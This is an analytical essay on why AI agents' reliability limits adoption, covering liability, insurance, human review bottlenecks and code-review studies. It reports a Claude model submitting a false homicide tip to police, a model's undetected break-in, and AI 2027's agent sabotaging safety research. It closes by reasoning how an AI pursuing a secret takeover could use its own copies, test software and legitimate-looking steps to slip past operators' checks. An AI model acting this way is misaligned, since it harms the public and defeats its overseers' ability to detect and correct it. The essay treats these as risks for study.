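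The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

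The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam label kept the tip from reaching detectives without anyone at Anthropic having to notice the mistake. A more convincing tip might have avoided that label and sent detectives after an innocent person.

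Anthropic responded by changing its training and turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Publishing the report may also help other developers, much as shared incident reports help airlines. However, the company did not name the organisations involved and left out some technical details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can learn less than Anthropic can.

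### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. A chatbot there said that passengers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. In fact, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and a page linked from the chatbot's answer said so. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and then asked for a refund, which the airline refused.

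In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

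The ruling binds no other court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, it is a clear example of compensation without explanation. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody outside the airline learned why the chatbot had given the wrong answer or how often it did so. The step most likely to prevent a repeat came a year before the ruling, when an employee read Moffatt's complaint and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

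The payment itself gave the airline little reason to improve. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each, and 20 of them win claims of C$812. The customers lose C$650,000, but the airline pays only C$16,240. If a repair costs C$50,000, it costs far less than the customers lose but more than the airline pays in claims. Regulators, class actions and bad publicity can bring the airline's costs closer to its customers' losses.

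### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice in controlling an airliner by hand at high altitude.

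In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez could have looked at the road, so the blame was partly fair. But any other driver would have had the same monotonous job, and federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

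A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing is seldom in a moral crumple zone, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes. An employee who has to approve 500 agent actions a day using only the agent's own summaries is much closer to one. Dismissing this employee after an accident gives the firm someone to blame but doesn't improve the approval step. Other reviewers may also learn to hide their mistakes, which would deprive the firm of the information it needs to fix the process.

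### Is it enough to make firms liable?

One view is that agents need no new kind of accountability. When a lift falls, its owner or manufacturer pays, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to inspect it. A firm that is liable for its agent's mistakes has the same reason to choose a better model, restrict its permissions or pay for more checks. The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied much the same reasoning, and Business Law Today concludes that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. Accountability is even easier in one respect when the agents are identical copies, because a firm that receives all the complaints about them can see a pattern that would be hard to find among a thousand different clerks.

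The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers cannot predict everything they will do, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for the result. Negligence claims such as Moffatt's raise a similar difficulty. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline had offered no evidence of any testing. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and could not have foreseen the wrong answer would have had a better defence, even though the customer would have been just as badly off.

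Strict liability closes much of this gap by making a firm pay even if it was not careless. The European Union's revised product liability directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. Producers can also generally avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

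Legislators can therefore close Matthias's gap for compensation, but not for reliability. Liability cannot prevent an error that nobody could have prevented, although a firm that expects to pay for such errors may keep agents away from the riskiest work.

Liability can also fall on the wrong firm. PocketOS could have limited its agent's access, but only Railway could have added a delay to every route for deleting data. If PocketOS alone had to compensate the car rental firms, Railway would have had less reason to add the delay. A court or a contract could divide the bill according to who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but software suppliers' contracts often cap what they owe, and a small firm may go bankrupt before paying for the damage its agent caused.

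### Insurance

Insurance guarantees that money is available, but a firm with full cover has less reason to be careful. Insurers can counter this by charging more for risky work or requiring precautions. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer of AI agents could similarly improve reliability by requiring separate backups, spending limits and regular tests with planted errors.

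Some insurers already sell cover for mistakes by AI systems, while others want to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One reason for caution is that customers using copies of the same model can all suffer losses at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer will pay about £10 million in a typical year and almost never more than £25 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails them all at once, the average is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The insurer could require customers to use different models, but that would help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

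## Whether the limit on AI adoption disappears or moves

The fourth premise is that people can add backups, tests, reviewers and insurance around AI agents at acceptable cost and speed. There are three main views of what happens to the reliability limit when they try.

In the most optimistic view, the limit disappears because AI can also do the checking and keeps getting cheaper. *AI 2027* assumes something close to this inside one AI laboratory, where agents take over the research and older agents monitor newer ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, a firm could run nine checks next year for less than it pays for one today. Nine checks would give much less than nine times the protection, though, because AI checkers tend to miss the same errors. The estimate also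 applies to a fixed level of skill, and a model that could check last year's work may not be good enough to check this year's.

A second view is that the limit moves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Others expect disputes over liability or the slow redesign of work to cause the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the redesign of work.

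The third view is that the limit stays wherever errors are irreversible or nobody can easily tell whether the work is correct. Rabanser and colleagues partly support this view. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely the other 99% of the time.

### How review time limits output

Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which three go on review, and AI reduces the other seven to nothing. The same people can then finish at most 3.3 times as many jobs. If review takes a share r of the original time and AI does the rest s times as fast, then:

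increase in output = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ s)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes this limit. If review takes 30% of the working time (r = 0.3), an AI that does the rest ten times as fast raises output 2.7-fold, and even an infinitely fast one would raise it only about 3.3-fold. To go beyond that, the firm has to spend less time on review.

It could have an AI system screen all the work and pass only a fifth of it to people. Human review would then take 6% of the original time, and the ceiling would rise to about 17-fold. How many errors remain depends on what the screening misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain an error, and people catch 80% of the errors in the documents they read. If they read everything, ten errors remain. If they read only the 200 documents that the AI selects, they miss 20% of the errors in those 200 and all of the errors in the other 800.

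| Share of errors in the 200 documents people read | Errors people catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 | 12 |
| 80% | 32 | 18 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 20% (no better than chance) | 8 | 42 |

In the second row, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. The firm also produces five times as many documents as it could with full review, so nine times as many errors reach its customers each month. The 80% catch rate is also a generous assumption, since reviewers in several experiments caught fewer than half of the errors.

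The 17-fold ceiling holds only if the selected documents take no longer to review than the others. If the AI sends reviewers the difficult ones and these take twice as long, the ceiling falls to about eightfold. Both ceilings also require that the people who used to write the documents now review them. A firm that keeps the same few reviewers on the same hours cannot increase its output unless they review each document less thoroughly or skip some.

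### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. He and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

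The researchers estimated how much of this growth came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Most of the remaining growth came in early 2026 and reached all developers at once, so the researchers cannot tell from the data how much of it AI caused. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

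The number of pull requests across the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%. Because the total tripled, these figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, or roughly the same number per reviewer, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

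Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This is the best evidence here that AI can take over much of the checking without obvious harm. However, developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Some faults surface months later, and others make the code harder to maintain without ever causing a visible failure. According to He and colleagues, their results count against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out hidden problems.

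The company's AI bill rose steeply even as the price of a given level of ability fell. Average monthly spending on Claude Code, one of its two main AI coding tools, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By April, this came to roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times the July figure. That is still far less than the cost of a few hours of an engineer's time, but falling prices need not reduce a firm's spending, because people may use much more AI.

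AI review is now common elsewhere too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers reported using AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI review because they had too many pull requests to read.

### From code to finished software

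If the human stages after coding slow the work, AI should increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. AI tools increased recorded code changes by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50% and software releases by 30%.

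The 180% rise in code changes includes the effect of agents that work unattended, but the figure for releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software directly. Without the agents, code changes rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that the next stage requires. An elasticity this low means that more of one can barely make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage, with AI output A and human effort H given equal weight:

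output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of AI-written code would raise it by only 26%. This limit is far below the 3.3-fold ceiling in the earlier example because human effort at the next stage is fixed here, while in the earlier example people could move from writing to reviewing. In Eastwood's article, Demirer advises firms to make that kind of move, shifting people and resources to the later stages of development.

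Besides reviewing code, people have to decide what to build, test it with users and improve it before release. The bottleneck may also lie outside the firm. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or perhaps customers had not yet found them, a problem that a better code reviewer would not fix.

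### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, uses AI to find security flaws in important software. After a month, Anthropic reported that the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, had asked the company to send reports more slowly. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them.

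Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck reviews that ledger critically in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. For the same date, Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 disclosed, or about 12%. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the two counts already disagreed in September. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still unfixed in November.

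These figures leave out fixes that Anthropic's partner companies make in their own software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI website, raises this limitation against VulnCheck's reading. Such fixes can be much faster than open-source fixes, which usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. Anthropic reported in May that businesses using one of its security tools had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code.

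Anthropic's new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves work from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment.

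Curl may be an unusual case. When security firms and Anthropic assessed 1,752 flaws that its model Claude had rated as serious, they confirmed that 90.6% were real. But a real flaw may be less severe than Claude's rating suggests. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most severe categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. A maintainer with time for ten reports therefore cannot rely on Claude's ratings to pick the ten that matter most.

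### How much human approval firms plan to keep

In August 2026, 56% of firms with autonomous agents let them change live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. A month earlier, the figure was 75%. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports both figures, which come from surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat.

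The fall is weaker evidence than it looks because the July and August surveys had different respondents. The August survey had 140, who had chosen to take part, and about 118 of them worked at firms that used such agents. The August group included more people with the final say over buying AI, but the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%, so this difference does not explain the change. However, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Firms seldom adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

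The August answers are more useful as a snapshot. Of the firms with agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk changes without human review, 24% were working towards it, and 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future. Past failures may explain some of this caution. Among firms that test AI before releasing it, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey does not show whether a human reviewer would have caught those failures.

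### Where no affordable check exists

Cheaper AI helps less when checking its work takes more than computing. Suppose an agent saves a firm £20 each time it performs a task, but a serious error would cause an irreversible loss of £10 million. On average, the saving covers the losses only if such errors happen less than once in 500,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of this from testing alone, the firm would need about 1.5 million trials without a serious error. It could simulate the trials cheaply, but a serious error may come from something the simulation leaves out. Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target from the American aviation regulator of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

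In other work, nobody knows the right answer. There is no test for whether two companies should merge or how long a prison sentence should be, as there is for whether a function adds up a bill correctly. A firm can ask 20 models about the merger for very little money, but if their answers all rest on the same mistaken assumption about the market, the firm may not find out for years.

A serious objection to the third view is that people already do this kind of work without an easy way to check it. Hospitals do not ask surgeons to prove that they make a fatal mistake less than once in 500,000 operations. An employer could reasonably ask only that an agent do at least as well as the people it replaces. That standard is easier to meet but hard to verify for rare disasters, because human records are also too short to show the rate precisely. If thousands of copies of an agent share a fault, that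 fault can do far more damage before anyone notices than one surgeon's mistake would.

Engineers can also make some irreversible actions reversible. Railway did this by delaying deletions, and a bank can hold a large transfer overnight. The third view is therefore strongest for actions that nobody can delay or undo, such as giving an emergency drug or publishing a secret. A firm may still let agents do some of these tasks, but it would be accepting a risk that it can't affordably remove.

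### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor see review as one of many obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe four stages between a technical advance and its effects on society. Researchers develop the capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model mainly speeds up the first.

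They give an example from ChatGPT. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, hardly any users had tried them. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected the right kind of model automatically. Automatic selection was a product improvement, and many users could have had the better answers months earlier. Institutions can take far longer to adapt. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

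One reply is that AI is already spreading faster than this account suggests, at least in software. Within months of the order to double output at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the same company needed ten months to reach its target, even with no limits on its developers' AI budgets, and that the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

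The difference between old and new code suggests another reply, which is that new firms can organise their work around agents from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change. If they do, the time an established firm needs to reorganise is a poor guide to how quickly its industry will change. New firms are more likely to do this in software than in medicine, where a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one.

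Critics also point out that slow institutions may delay a transformation without making it smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects. Part of the dispute is whether past technologies are a good guide to AI, which can do some of the work of adoption itself, such as connecting old databases or training staff.

A further reply is that firms may have too little incentive to keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. But this commercial pressure weakens as an organisation's barriers get better at catching accidental errors. A firm might build a profitable service on a model with dangerous tendencies because its tests and permission limits stop the ordinary mistakes that would otherwise drive customers away. Competition could also lead firms to release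 AI systems with known faults, especially if being first is worth more than the faults cost.

### Why AI research may change first

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers AI's ability to improve itself central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, models could become much more capable even if hospitals and courts adopt them slowly.

A laboratory can build checks faster than a hospital or a court. It owns its code and can change its review rules without asking a regulator, and most failed experiments waste only computing time. Many experiments produce a numerical result, such as a benchmark score, within hours or days. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and it cannot undo a death. A higher court can overturn a ruling on appeal, but it also relies on judgement and has no known correct answer to compare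 the ruling with.

Some evidence suggests that laboratories fix their own systems quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) compares that number with the 629 known patches in open-source projects. The internal issues may have been much smaller, so the comparison is only suggestive. But laboratories can also overlook serious failures. Anthropic, for example, did not discover a January break-in by one of its models until August.

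In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress at the fictional leading laboratory eventually runs about 50 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. By Amdahl's law, everything that AI does not speed up could then take at most 2% of the original research time. If large training runs and human decisions took 20% and AI could not shorten them, research would go at most five times as fast. The scenario accounts for a shortage of computing power for experiments, which its agents partly offset by choosing experiments better. A central uncertainty in the forecast is whether real agents could choose experiments well enough to reach a 50-fold speedup.

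*AI 2027* tells a story in which some checks fail to keep pace. The laboratory can easily tell that its agents are making progress, but it struggles to tell whether they are trustworthy. Older agents, with some human help, find circumstantial evidence that the newest one has been sabotaging safety research, and the company has to decide whether to keep using it. This is an example of the third view within the laboratory itself. The laboratory can easily verify a higher benchmark score, but it can't learn from any score what an agent will do once it no longer needs its operators' approval.

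Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits lie outside the laboratory, where self-improving AI cannot remove them. They say AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so organisations and governments have many opportunities to intervene. They also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so does not look especially hard. In *AI 2027*, governments get past the limits outside the laboratory by creating special economic zones where robot factories are exempt from the usual rules. That would be a political decision, and voters or courts could oppose it.

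Both accounts could be partly right. If laboratories automated much of their research while hospitals and courts changed slowly, the gap between what AI can do and what organisations allow it to do would widen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more capable agents would be a harder test of their argument, since they regard capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

### An AI working against its operators

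Suppose an AI system's secret plan to seize power has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the plan. The plan would succeed about 37% of the time. If a checker caught and corrected 90% of the errors before they did harm, the success rate would rise to about 90%. An AI system acting against its operators could not ask them to review the plan, and their permission limits and monitoring would hinder it. It might therefore be less reliable at a takeover than at the work its operators support.

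This is somewhat reassuring, but there are reasons to doubt it. Copies of the AI could check the plan, though imperfectly. Automated tests find bugs in a program regardless of its purpose, so an agent could use a laboratory's own test software to debug code written for a hidden purpose. Many of the steps might also look like legitimate work, which the operators would review and correct without knowing what it was for. And a failed step ruins the plan only if someone notices it and understands what it means.
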